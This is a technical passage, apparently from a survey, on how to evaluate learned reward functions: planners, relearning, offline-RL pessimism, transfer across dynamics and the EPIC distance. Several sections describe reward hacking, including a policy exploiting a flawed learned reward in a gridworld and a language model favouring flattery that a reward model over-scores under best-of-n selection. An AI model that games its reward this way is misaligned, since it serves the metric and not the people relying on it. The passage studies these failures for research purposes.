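MountainCar has continuous states, but the methods need a table of transition probabilities. Sanghvi and colleagues divided position and velocity into 100 steps each, which gives 10,000 states, and estimated the transitions from the expert's recorded trajectories. For each state and action, they averaged the recorded outcomes of that action, giving more weight to outcomes recorded from nearby states.

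They do not say which transition function they used for scoring. EVD needs one to compute the optimal policies, and they describe only the estimated one for this task, so they presumably used it for scoring too. If so, the MountainCar scores are regrets in the learned model rather than in the real environment. They found that all the methods performed about equally well from around 400 trajectories. This comparison may still hold, since all the methods used the same kind of estimate. But experts seldom take bad actions, so the estimate is least reliable for the policies that a faulty reward would produce. Running each policy in the original simulator would have shown whether this mattered.

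### Setting up a comparison

A comparison of inference methods should score every learned reward with the same exact planner, using the true dynamics. A faulty model can distort the ranking even when every method shares it, as in the Safe and Risky example. Only one component of the inference method should change at a time, such as the assumed bias, the accuracy of the inference planner or the amount of data. Soft value iteration and Algorithm 1 differ in both the type of planner and the noise assumption, so separating the two effects requires extra conditions. An exact Boltzmann planner would have been the most useful addition to Shah and colleagues' experiment.

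The output policy's return should have its own column, measured in the same environment and from the same start states. If the reward scores well but the output policy scores badly, planning again from the reward may be enough. A policy that scores well even though its reward scores badly may still be worth using where it was tested, but nobody should give that reward to another planner. Results should also be reported for each demonstrator, because the overall averages in Shah and colleagues' experiment would have hidden that the exact planner did better in every noise-free comparison.

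## When the planner is itself a learning algorithm

A simulated robot with many joints has too many states for value iteration, and nobody can write out its transition probabilities. The true dynamics exist only as a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Benchmarks for such environments usually score a learned reward by using reinforcement learning (RL). An agent starts with a random policy, acts in the simulator, and adjusts the policy towards actions that led to more reward. The main alternative is using the simulator to search ahead before each action, which has the horizon and budget problems described earlier.

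When RL is the planner, every next state comes from the true dynamics T, so errors in a learned dynamics model can't affect the policy. But RL may never find the best policy for a reward, and the resulting poor behavior can look just like a fault in the reward.

### False negatives

Gleave and colleagues call it a false negative when the reward matches what the user wants but the policy trained on it does badly because RL failed to optimise the reward.

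In the corridor from the section on exact planning, an agent that explores at random usually reaches the near goal, worth 1, before the far one, worth 10. It may settle on the near goal and earn a true return of 1 even though it trained on the true reward. An agent whose learned reward swaps the two goals' values also earns 1, but it does so because its reward is wrong.

The learned return, which is a policy's return under the reward it trained on, can distinguish these cases, while the true return cannot.

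| Reward used for training | True return of the trained policy | Its learned return | Learned return of walking to the far goal | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 1 | 10 | Optimisation |
| Goals swapped | 1 | 10 | 1 | The reward |

The check needs a second policy for comparison, such as the demonstrator's or one trained on the true reward. If the second policy has a higher learned return than the policy trained on the learned reward, RL has missed a better policy, and the low score may be a false negative. If the second policy has a lower learned return but a higher true return, the learned reward ranks the two policies in the wrong order. This is a fault in the reward even if the optimiser is poor, but it doesn't show how much true return the best policy for that reward would lose.

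*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a fault of this kind in a small grid where an agent should water every tomato. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato, but one method, trained on 1,800 comparisons between pairs of episodes, learned a reward that counts every visit. The resulting policy stayed on a single tomato, which scores very well under the learned reward but very poorly under the true one.

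### Checking the optimiser

The basic control is to train on the true reward with the same algorithm for the same number of steps. Gleave and colleagues did this in a simulated maze where a point mass has to get around a wall to reach a goal, averaging over nine random seeds. In a second maze, with the wall in a different place, policies trained on the true reward had a mean return of −6.59, compared with −5.04 for policies trained on a reward learned from preference comparisons. Under exact planning, no learned reward can lead to a higher true return than the true reward itself, so unless the gap is due to chance, the policies trained on the true reward fell at least 1.55 short of the optimal return.

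If a benchmark used −6.59 as the best possible return, the learned reward would therefore have negative regret. The highest true return that any policy has achieved is a safer reference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues take their upper bound from training on the true reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RL algorithm. They shortened the training to save computation, and checked that the true reward still led to the highest achievable return, or to one within a standard deviation of it. This check is useful, but it covers only the true reward, and a learned reward may take longer to optimise.

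Several seeds are necessary because RL results vary a lot between runs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues started with three seeds and later added six for their main comparisons. They dropped the two best and two worst results and averaged the middle five, because some returns were heavily skewed or fell into two clusters. Each seed repeated the whole experiment, from the preference labels to the final policy, so the spread includes random variation from both learning the reward and optimising it.

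In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned ten rewards in each condition and trained five new policies on each reward, a design that can separate errors in the reward from failures of the optimiser. If the five policies for one reward get very different returns, the optimiser is unreliable. If all five fail, either the reward is wrong or this optimiser can't optimise it. The best of the five policies for estimating the EVD is the one with the highest learned return, since it is closest to optimal for the learned reward. Choosing the one with the highest true return would use information that the learned reward doesn't contain.

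When tuning the planner, evaluators should also try the same number of settings for each reward and choose among them by learned return. Settings tuned on the true reward, or on one method's rewards, give those rewards an advantage.

The scale of a reward also matters because the best learning rate can depend on it, as McKinney and colleagues point out. They normalise the learned rewards so that the same settings suit all of them. Dividing a reward by a positive number never changes the optimal policy, but subtracting its mean can change it if episodes vary in length, as the constant rewards in the corridor showed.

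### Why the policy trained alongside a reward is a poor judge of it

Scoring a method's output policy can be misleading, even though it is convenient because the policy already exists and needs no further training. Gleave and colleagues show this with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a policy to imitate an expert and a second network to tell the two apart. They tested one version whose reward depends only on the state and another whose reward also depends on the action.

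| Reward | True return of the policy trained alongside it | True return of new policies trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 |
| AIRL, state only | −5.43 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state and action | −5.05 | −30.7 |

Both AIRL rewards look about as good as the true reward when judged by the policies in the middle column, but new policies trained on them did far worse. Failed optimisation is unlikely to explain this, since the same training worked well with the true reward and with two other learned rewards. The AIRL rewards were also roughly ten times further from the true reward than those two were, according to a direct measure of distance that requires no training.

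The way AIRL learns its reward explains the gap. Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-AIRL*, give the second network's estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert as

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / [ exp f(s, a) + π(a | s) ]

where f is the learned reward and π is the policy. Training raises f for the expert's actions and lowers it for the policy's. Once the policy matches the expert, the best estimate is ½ wherever the two of them go, so f(s, a) must equal log π(a | s) there. Where neither goes, the data do not constrain f at all. A policy that starts from scratch spends its early training in exactly those places.

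The original policy trained on a series of earlier versions of the reward, each of which corrected whatever the policy was doing wrong at the time, so it never had to learn from the final reward alone.

Hybrid-AIRL makes the policy even less informative about the reward, because it also trains the policy to copy the expert's actions directly:

policy loss = (1 − α) × AIRL loss + α × imitation loss

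With α = 1 the learned reward has no effect on the policy, which could still perform well. Silue and colleagues report more stable and more sample-efficient learning than AIRL on standard control tasks and in poker, but the imitation term could produce these gains without any improvement in the reward. They recognize that a policy can do well under a learned reward and badly under the original one. When the true rewards for the expert's actions are available, they train f to match those rewards, but this too constrains f only along the expert's trajectories. Freezing the learned reward and training new policies on it would show whether it has improved.

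### Relearning

Relearning means freezing a learned reward and training a new policy on it from scratch. It is the EVD procedure with RL as the scoring planner. McKinney and colleagues devoted a whole study to relearning. They credit an early version on Atari games to Ibarz and colleagues, whose 2018 paper describes it in half a page.

Their rewards came from preferences rather than demonstrations. A policy called the sampler acts in the environment, and a labeller chooses the better of two short clips of its behaviour. The reward network learns to predict these choices, assuming that

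P(clip 1 preferred) = exp R₁ / ( exp R₁ + exp R₂ )

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two clips. The sampler then trains on the updated reward and produces new clips. The labeller in these experiments was a program that applied the formula to the true reward.

The main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running body with a reward for speed and a small penalty for effort. McKinney and colleagues varied the sampler's budget, the total number of steps it trains for while the reward is being learned, up to 8 million. They kept the number of comparisons at 2,000. A larger budget raised the sampler's true return but lowered the relearners' return. Anyone who judged the learned rewards by the sampler's return would have picked the largest budget, which produced the worst rewards for training new policies.

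They looked at the clips for an explanation. With a budget of 8 million steps, the sampler soon became good, so nearly all the clips showed fast running. With 1 million, the clips ranged from bad to good. They suspect that the reward network in the 8-million-step case overfitted to good behaviour and therefore gave poor guidance to a new policy, which starts out bad.

If so, some of these failures could be false negatives. A reward can have the right optimal policy and still not guide an untrained agent towards it. Comparing returns under the final learned reward would help to settle this. If the sampler's return is higher than the relearner's, then RL got stuck. If it is lower, the reward ranks some worse behaviour above good running. The true returns that McKinney and colleagues report for HalfCheetah fit both explanations. Either way, the reward is poor for training new agents with the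 same algorithm.

The effect disappeared in a 10-by-10 grid, where McKinney and colleagues computed a nearly optimal policy for the learned reward instead of training one. The relearners did slightly better than the samplers, and larger budgets did not noticeably hurt them. The researchers suggest that in such a small environment the sampler either finds the optimal policy or fails to explore at all, so a subtler decline is unlikely. The result is also consistent with optimisation difficulty causing part of the decline in HalfCheetah, but the two tasks differ in too many ways to be sure.

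Another grid provides clearer evidence of faulty rewards, because the policy there was also computed directly. It has two rooms joined by a narrow gap, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. Samplers rarely left the inner room, so the clips contained little information about the outer one. Over 20 seeds with a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, and almost as many did much worse, with a return near zero. The network had accidentally assigned high rewards to some places in the outer room, and these could draw the new policy away from the inner one.

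With an ensemble of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. Five networks seldom make the same accidental error, so averaging them lowers the false peaks. The samplers' returns barely changed, so scoring only the samplers would have missed the improvement. McKinney and colleagues caution that ensembles and less sampler training, which work in these simple tasks, may not work at a larger scale.

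Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran a similar test on repaired rewards. Their repair method starts from a reward written by a person and learns a correction from preferences. They trained new policies on the repaired rewards with three seeds, in simulations of traffic control, pandemic lockdowns and insulin treatment, and the policies were close to optimal in all three. When they continued training well past the number of steps used during the repair, performance held up in the traffic task and improved in the pandemic task, but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task.

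They conclude that it is probably best to train a new policy for as many steps as the repair used. This is sensible for someone who needs a working policy, but the deterioration matters more for judging the reward, because it suggests that the shorter training stopped before it could exploit a remaining fault. A weak optimiser can therefore make a bad reward look good, as well as make a good one look bad. A benchmark should report the true return at several training lengths, including some much longer than the method's designers used.

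### When offline learning hides a wrong reward

Offline RL trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded transitions, without access to the environment. The data don't cover many actions, so most offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they treat unfamiliar actions as likely to turn out badly. This pessimism can almost completely hide a fault in the reward.

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the true rewards in standard datasets with three kinds of wrong ones: zero everywhere, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. They trained about 16,000 agents, using five algorithms on simulated walking and running, robot-arm tasks and a set of safety tasks. The table shows some of the walking and running results, averaged over ten seeds. ATAC and CQL are two of the algorithms, and a score of 100 is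 roughly expert level.

| Body, dataset and algorithm | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium (ATAC) | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay (ATAC) | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium (CQL) | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium (CQL) | 57.2 | 43.2 | 43.5 | 42.7 |

On the hopper's medium dataset, all three wrong rewards beat the true one. Copying the recorded behaviour scored only 53.3, so the agents were not just imitating the data. Part of the wrong rewards' lead arose because Li and colleagues had removed the final transitions, where the hopper falls, from only the datasets with wrong rewards. With the same transitions removed, the true reward scored 88.1, still a few points behind.

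Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem:

maximise G_r̃(π) subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ 0

Here r̃ is the reward in the data, and c is 1 for any state and action that the data do not cover and 0 otherwise. The constraint forces the agent to stay within the data for as long as it runs. In the hopper's medium dataset, an episode ends when the hopper falls, and longer episodes have higher returns. To stay within the data, the hopper therefore has to stay upright, and if it does so the way the recorded ones did, it also moves forward. With a reward of zero, the agents stayed up for an average of 999.7 steps out of 1,000, compared with 808 with the true reward and 457 in the data.

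This stops working in the other rows. The medium-replay data come from many different policies, so the agent can stay within them in many ways and needs the reward to choose a good one. HalfCheetah cannot fall and every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so survival provides no information about speed. Agents trained there on the wrong rewards did little more than imitate the data. The algorithm also matters, since CQL was far more sensitive to the reward on the walker's medium data than ATAC was on the hopper's.

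The tuning also favoured the wrong rewards. Li and colleagues used the true score to choose the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and reward, which someone with only the wrong reward could not have done. They tuned on two seeds and used ten new ones for the final results, which guarded against inflated tuning scores. For example, an algorithm called PSPI, trained on random rewards, scored 101.1 during tuning but 58.8 in the final test.

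For a benchmark that scores learned rewards with offline RL, this means that a high score may come from the dataset. On the hopper's medium data, a learned reward that scored 92 would have done no better than random numbers. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a control, and they turn the results into a measure of how much the data help:

estimated bias = J* / max( J* − min(J_zero, J_random, J_reversed), 0 )

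J* is the best attainable return, and the other terms are the true returns with the three wrong rewards. With 100 as the best score, the bias is about 11.8 for the hopper's medium data and 1.9 for its medium-replay data. The bias is infinite if even the worst of the three wrong rewards leads to the best return, in which case results on the dataset provide no information about a reward.

The controls must use the same algorithm, data and tuning procedure as the learned rewards. If training on the reversed reward works about as well as training on the true one, the comparison should exclude that dataset. When a benchmark has a simulator, training the agent in it can avoid the problem, because the agent can try unfamiliar actions instead of assuming they lead to bad outcomes.

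### Language models

Text generation is unusual because its transition function is both exact and trivial. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the next state is the text with that token added:

T( text + token | text, token ) = 1

Within a single response, no learned model is needed to predict what an action does, but one is needed for conversations and tool use, where the next state also depends on what the user or the tool does.

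Exact planning is still infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. The reward usually comes from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. An approximate optimiser has to find responses that the reward model scores highly. Since the dynamics are known, the optimiser is the main remaining confound.

Checking how often a reward model agrees with people's choices doesn't require an optimiser, but high accuracy does not guarantee good results once something optimises against the model. For example, suppose 98% of a language model's responses have a true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 2% are pure flattery, with a quality of 0. One reward model ranks ordinary responses perfectly but puts flattery above everything else, and it gets about 96% of random pairs right. A coarser reward model only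 separates responses above 0.5 from those below it, and picks at random when both are on the same side. It gets 75% right.

The optimiser is best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The table shows the average true quality of the chosen response.

| Responses sampled (n) | Chosen by true quality | Chosen by the model with the blind spot | Chosen by the coarse model |
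|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.75 |

With four responses, the more accurate model gives the better result. With 64, at least one response is probably flattery, and the more accurate model always picks it. This fault barely affects the accuracy figure, because random pairs rarely include the responses that a strong optimiser finds. Testing at one value of n is also not enough, because the ranking of the two models depends on n.

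McKinney and colleagues cite findings from real language models that fit this pattern. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model predicted people's preferences less accurately for responses it scored more highly, which are the ones an optimiser selects. Stiennon and colleagues found that a language model trained for too long against a reward model learned to exploit it.

RL on a reward model usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a penalty of strength λ, the optimal policy is

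π(response | prompt) ∝ π₀(response | prompt) × exp( r̂ / λ )

where π₀ is the original model and r̂ is the reward model's score. The penalty plays much the same role as pessimism in offline RL. If the original model is good enough, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note, the penalty can lead to a good policy even when the reward is flawed. The matching control is the original model itself, since a constant reward leaves it unchanged. A reward model deserves credit only for the improvement over that baseline.

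As with a softmax planner, comparing two reward models at the same λ partly compares their scales. Best-of-n avoids this because it depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses.

Judging the chosen responses requires a proxy for r*, since people's true preferences are not available as a function. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a separate reward on a large set of human data and using it to evaluate rewards learned from less. This makes repeated tests practical, but if the two rewards share an error, responses that exploit it will score highly under both.

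## Scoring the same reward under several transition functions

A perfect score under the true dynamics shows that the best policy for the learned reward is also optimal for the true reward in that environment. The learned reward can still be wrong about everything that policy avoids, which Gleave and colleagues call a false positive. In their example, a user prefers state X to Y and Y to Z, but the learned reward ranks X first, then Z, then Y. As long as the agent can reach X, it goes there and gets a perfect score. If a change in the environment puts X out of reach, the agent goes to Z, the state the user likes least.

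The order of Y and Z has no effect on the best policy in the first environment, so more exact planning there can't reveal this error. The remedy is to keep the reward fixed, change the transition function and plan again.

### A second environment for Safe and Risky

In the choice between Safe and Risky, reward A (pit at −100) got a full score when Risky had a 0.6 chance of reaching the goal, and reward B (pit at −2) lost 2. Now suppose a second real environment where that chance is 0.9. Some planners in the earlier table wrongly assumed 0.9, but here it is the true chance, and the planner uses it.

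| Reward | Value of Risky under this reward | Choice | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward (pit at −10) | 8 | Risky | 8 |
| A (pit at −100) | −1 | Safe | 4 |
| B (pit at −2) | 8.8 | Risky | 8 |

The first environment reveals the fault in B and the second reveals the fault in A. Only the true reward is best in both. But passing both tests doesn't prove that a reward is correct, since any pit penalty between 5 and 50 passes. Two more environments, with chances of 0.68 and 0.72, would narrow the range to between 8.75 and about 11.4.

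### Choosing the test environments

Under the true reward, the right choice switches from Safe to Risky at a chance of 0.7. Environments close to this point reveal small errors in the penalty, but a wrong choice at 0.68 or 0.72 lowers the expected true return by only 0.4. Environments further away reveal only larger errors, which lower the return more. A good set of tests includes both kinds of environment. A benchmark's designer can find the switching points by planning for r* under many transition functions.

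The changes to the dynamics should be ones under which a user would expect the reward to still work, such as a blocked route or a weaker motor. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) distinguishes changes to the agent's body from changes to its surroundings, and both are worth testing. The discount factor and start states should stay the same, so that any change in the score comes from the dynamics.

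The true reward also has to stay the same across transition functions. The designer should store the rewards for the goal and the pit separately, because a single average reward for Risky is correct only at the original odds.

In each environment, the evaluator repeats the exact-planning procedure for both r̂ and r*. As a control, the evaluator can also run the policy that was optimal for r* in the original environment, unchanged, in the new one. If that policy is still nearly optimal, the new environment is a weak test, because an agent could pass by repeating its old behaviour.

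The mean regret across environments can hide serious failures. If the probability of reaching the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, reward A has a mean regret of 0.6 and reward B has a mean regret of 0.4. But A's regret is almost 5 when the probability is just below 0.945, and B's is almost 4 when it is just above 0.5. Evaluators should therefore report the worst regret beside the mean, along with the environment that produced it. They should also report the number of environments tested, because a larger sample tends to contain a worse case.

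Random sampling can also miss a fault. B makes the wrong choice only when the chance is between 0.5 and 0.7, so about 11% of the time, none of ten random environments would reveal its fault.

### One hundred random environments

Yao and colleagues tested their learned rewards in this way. Their experts share a reward but have different discount factors, which the learner has to infer. For each of three small domains they generated 100 random transition functions, each with a random discount factor. In the two grid domains, they varied how often the agent moves in a direction it didn't intend. They then computed optimal policies for r* and r̂ in every environment and averaged the relative loss:

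error = (1/100) Σₙ [ Gₙ( π*ₙ(r*) ) − Gₙ( π*ₙ(r̂) ) ] / Gₙ( π*ₙ(r*) )

Gₙ is the true return in environment n, and both policies are optimal for that environment.

Yao and colleagues used a domain with four states, where the agent can try to go straight to a final state worth 10, or first pass through a state worth 6 or 7 that is harder to reach. They gave the learner two experts' policies and tried a grid of discount factors. For every pair of different discount factors, they found a reward that reproduced both policies exactly, but about 40% of these rewards had an error above 0.5 in the random environments. A perfect fit to the experts' policies was therefore poor evidence that a reward would work in other environments.

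The discount factor changes along with the dynamics, so you can't tell from the error which change caused a failure. Changing both makes sense because they wanted rewards that work for agents with other planning horizons, but a test of dynamics alone should hold the discount factor fixed. Dividing by the best return is also risky in the two grid domains, where each step has a negative reward and the best return can be negative, as it was in the sailing experiment.

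For the full problem with three experts, they report a mean error of 0.039 and a standard deviation of 0.117 for one algorithm on one of the grids. If that spread is across environments, the reward was probably almost perfect in most of them and poor in a few, so the worst case would have been useful to report. On the other grid, both of their algorithms had an error of zero, so that test did not distinguish between them.

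### A moved wall and a disabled ant

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), which introduced AIRL, tests transfer with a few large changes instead of many random ones. In one test, a point mass learns to reach a goal by going around the left side of a wall. The wall then moves so that the only way past it is on the right. In another, a simulated four-legged "ant" learns to run, and then two of its legs shrink and their joints become about 150 times harder to move. The old behaviour no longer works in either test.

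For each test, Fu and colleagues learned a reward in the original environment and trained a new policy on it in the changed one. They included two useful references, a policy trained on the true reward in the changed environment and an imitation policy carried over from the original one. These are the mean returns of the disabled ant over five runs:

| Method | True return |
|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
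| New policy trained on an AIRL reward that depends only on the state | 130.3 |
| Imitation policy from the original ant | −58.8 |

The ant trained on the AIRL reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its two working legs, a gait quite different from the original ant's. The imitation policy didn't move forwards at all. The AIRL reward clearly carried over something useful, though its policy got only 41% of the return achieved by training on the true reward. Since RL was the planner, part of that gap could come from the optimiser.

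Rewards that also depended on the action did not transfer in either test. In the original environments, however, the version of AIRL that learned these rewards produced policies with higher returns than the state-only version on all four standard tasks, with returns of 1,840 versus 892 on HalfCheetah. A benchmark that scored only output policies in the original environment would have ranked the version whose rewards did not transfer higher.

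Fu and colleagues also ran a small test without RL, planning by soft value iteration under a new transition function in random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. The state-only reward matched the performance of the true reward, while the other reward did only slightly better than acting at random. State-only rewards don't always work this well in practice. In the previous section, new policies trained on a state-only AIRL reward did badly in a similar point-mass maze.

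### Why rewards that depend on actions can break

Potential shaping is harmless under every transition function as long as the shaping term uses the state that the agent actually reaches. A reward that depends only on the current state and action can't do this. It has to include an average over next states instead:

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The average uses the transition function from training. When the dynamics change, r̂ still contains the old average, so the shaping terms no longer cancel.

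The unrestricted version of AIRL is an extreme case. Its ideal reward measures how good each action was compared with the alternatives in the training environment. For the choice with a 0.6 chance, that would be 0 for Safe and −2 for Risky, up to a constant. A planner using this reward gets a perfect score in the first environment, but it chooses Safe whatever the odds, so it earns only 4 of the possible 8 in the second.

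Fu and colleagues therefore restrict the reward to the state and learn the shaping separately:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the reward to keep and h absorbs the shaping. They prove that, in a deterministic environment where the true reward depends only on the state, g equals the true reward plus a constant. Their proof also requires the dynamics to link all the states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, and chains of links count too. Any shaping left in g would have to give linked states the same potential, since otherwise the reward would depend on the action. If all the states are linked, the potential is the same everywhere, and only a constant remains. (Even a constant can change the best policy if the agent can end the episode early, as the corridor example showed.)

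They state a more general version for random transitions, but the linking condition is not enough there. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) give a counterexample in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, though they use it to make a different point. It has two states, with a true reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. Whatever the agent does, it moves to state 0 with probability 0.75 and to state 1 otherwise. The states are linked, but actions make no difference, so a noisy expert chooses at random. The true reward with its sign reversed also depends only on the state and explains this behaviour equally well.

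### Learning from experts in different environments

Another way to learn a transferable reward is to watch experts who share a reward but act under different dynamics. Each expert's policy determines the reward only up to a set of shaping changes, which depends on the transition function. If two experts' sets have only constants in common, their complete policies together determine the reward up to a constant.

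Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this condition is too weak when the learner has only a sample of demonstrations. In their example, a second expert acts in an environment where one action in state 0 is very slightly more likely than the other to keep the expert there. Knowing both experts' complete policies is enough to rule out the reversed reward, but the second expert's preference between the actions is so slight that a realistic number of demonstrations may not reveal it.

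Suppose a learner settles on the reversed reward and uses it in a third environment, where the agent always moves from state 0 to state 1 and can then stay or go back. An exact planner goes back every time. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an equal chance of starting in either state, its true return is 5, compared with 9.5 for staying in state 1.

The accuracy of the learned reward therefore depends on how much the experts' environments differ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this difference with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to higher dimensions. In the two-state example, the rewards that fit each expert form a line if we ignore constants. Sampling error widens each line into a strip, and the true reward lies where the strips cross. If they cross at a small angle, the overlap is long and thin, so the learned reward can be far from the true one.

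They prove that, for two experts,

regret under any transition function ≤ δ / ( c · sin²(θ/2) )

δ is the larger of the two experts' regrets under the learned reward, so it measures how well that reward explains them. θ is the second principal angle between the two transition functions (the first is always zero, because every environment leaves constants undetermined). The constant c depends on the environments and on how noisy the experts are. When θ is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large.

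The guarantee for a reward learned from one expert covers only transfer to similar dynamics. Its bound includes a term that depends on the largest principal angle between the old and new transition functions, and fitting the demonstrations better doesn't reduce that term.

Both results assume that the experts act randomly to some degree, and that the agent visits every state with some minimum frequency. The regret also includes a bonus for randomness, so it isn't quite the EVD. For the usual noise model, with five actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the bound is more than 10¹⁷ times δ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe the guarantees as worst-case. The theory is more useful for choosing between pairs of environments than for predicting a score.

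In one experiment, two experts moved around a grid, one with a north wind and the other with an east wind, which sometimes pushed them an extra square. The learned reward was then tested in two other environments, one with a south wind and one with no wind but with the effects of the actions swapped. When the winds were stronger, the two experts' dynamics differed more, and the learned rewards transferred better to both test environments.

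### Choosing where to watch the expert

Demonstrations take a lot of effort to collect, so Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environment for each one. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they calculate how strongly the expert's behaviour in each environment would respond to a change in each part of the reward. If the response is strong, the learner can infer a lot about that part from a few demonstrations there. Their algorithm first goes through all the available environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the environment that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty.

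They prove that, after the first phase, the worst regret across the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. This rate doesn't depend on the number of environments, but the length of the first phase does. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how noisy the expert is.

One experiment used 100 demonstrations and ten training environments with 20 states and 5 actions, then tested each method in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst regret, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. In the "evenly different" sets, every pair of environments differs substantially. In the "mixed" sets, some pairs are much more alike than others.

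| How the learner gets its demonstrations | Evenly different | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the environment from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Takes turns first, then chooses | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Takes turns throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Uses a single environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Uses a single environment and copies the actions without learning a reward | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Variety mattered most when all the environments were very different from one another, and in that case choosing among them added little. In the mixed sets, choosing from the start reduced the worst regret by about a third compared with taking them in turn. It also did better than the two-phase method that the proof covers, so the first phase may often be unnecessary.

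In the last two rows, learned rewards transferred better than copied actions when the demonstrations came from several environments, but worse when they came from only one. Learning a reward from a single environment may therefore not provide the better transfer that is the usual reason for learning one.

Sometimes the most informative environment is one where the expert cannot succeed. In a set of 100 random mazes, the algorithm often chose mazes with every goal walled off. The expert wandered evenly around the open squares in those mazes, which showed that no open square was worth more than another. When the algorithm chose mazes from the start, it needed 20 demonstrations to match the worst regret that taking turns achieved with 100.

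### When the demonstrations lack the information

A reward may fail in a new environment because the demonstrations lacked the information needed there. Reward A fails for this reason, so blaming the algorithm would be unfair. An expert who always picks Safe at a chance of 0.6 shows only that the pit penalty is above 5, so a penalty of 100 fits the demonstrations as well as 10 does. Reward B's penalty of 2, however, contradicts the expert's choice, so the error must come from the inference, perhaps from assuming the wrong odds.

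Each reward would still mislead an agent in one of the two environments. The low score is therefore a fair assessment of the reward, but judging the algorithm requires more evidence.

One check is to find the range of rewards that fit the demonstrations and plan with each of them in the new environment. At a chance of 0.9, penalties between 5 and 50 lead to the right choice and larger ones to the wrong choice, so the demonstrations don't determine which choice is right. An algorithm that picks the right penalty there does so through a good assumption or by luck. Giving every algorithm the same demonstrations also helps, because the same information is then missing for all of them.

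Adding demonstrations can separate the two causes more directly. Villin and colleagues prove a two-part bound on the regret in a new environment. One part shrinks as the expert provides more demonstrations in the available environments. The other comes from aspects of the reward that none of those environments reveal, so more demonstrations there can't reduce it. If the regret levels off with more demonstrations in the same environments but falls once the expert also acts under other dynamics, missing information was probably the cause. In the Safe and Risky example, a single demonstration at a chance of 0.9 would show the expert picking Risky, which rules out any penalty above 50. If an algorithm still returned reward A after that, the algorithm would be at fault.

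Adding an expert with a different discount factor can also provide extra information. When Yao and colleagues added a third such expert to their four-state domain, no reward fit unless the discount factors were correct.

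## Comparing rewards without planning

All the scores so far come from a policy, so they depend on the planner as well as the reward. A reward distance needs no policy because it compares the learned and true rewards transition by transition, after removing differences that cannot affect behaviour. Gleave and colleagues built the first such distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), partly because a policy trained on a good reward can still perform badly.

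### EPIC step by step

The first step, canonicalisation, removes potential shaping. For every transition, EPIC replaces the reward with

C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[ γ r(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γ r(S, A, S′) ]

Here S and S′ are states drawn independently from a chosen distribution, and A is a randomly drawn action. The formula adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′, subtracts the average reward for leaving s, and subtracts a constant. If shaping raises the potential of s, every reward for leaving s falls by the same amount. This lowers r(s, a, s′) and the average that the formula subtracts from it equally, so the change cancels. The potential of s′ cancels in the same way.

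Suppose a world has two states, 0 and 1, and the true reward is 1 for every move that ends in state 1. With γ = 0.9, shaping this reward with a potential of 5 in state 1 and 0 in state 0 produces a reward that looks quite different.

| Move | True reward | Shaped copy | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 to 0 | 0 | −5 | −0.5 |
| 1 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

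In the shaped copy, leaving state 0 earns 2.75 on average and leaving state 1 earns −2.25, for an overall average of 0.25. The canonical reward for moving from 0 to 1 is therefore 5.5 + 0.9 × (−2.25) − 2.75 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.5, the same as for the true reward.

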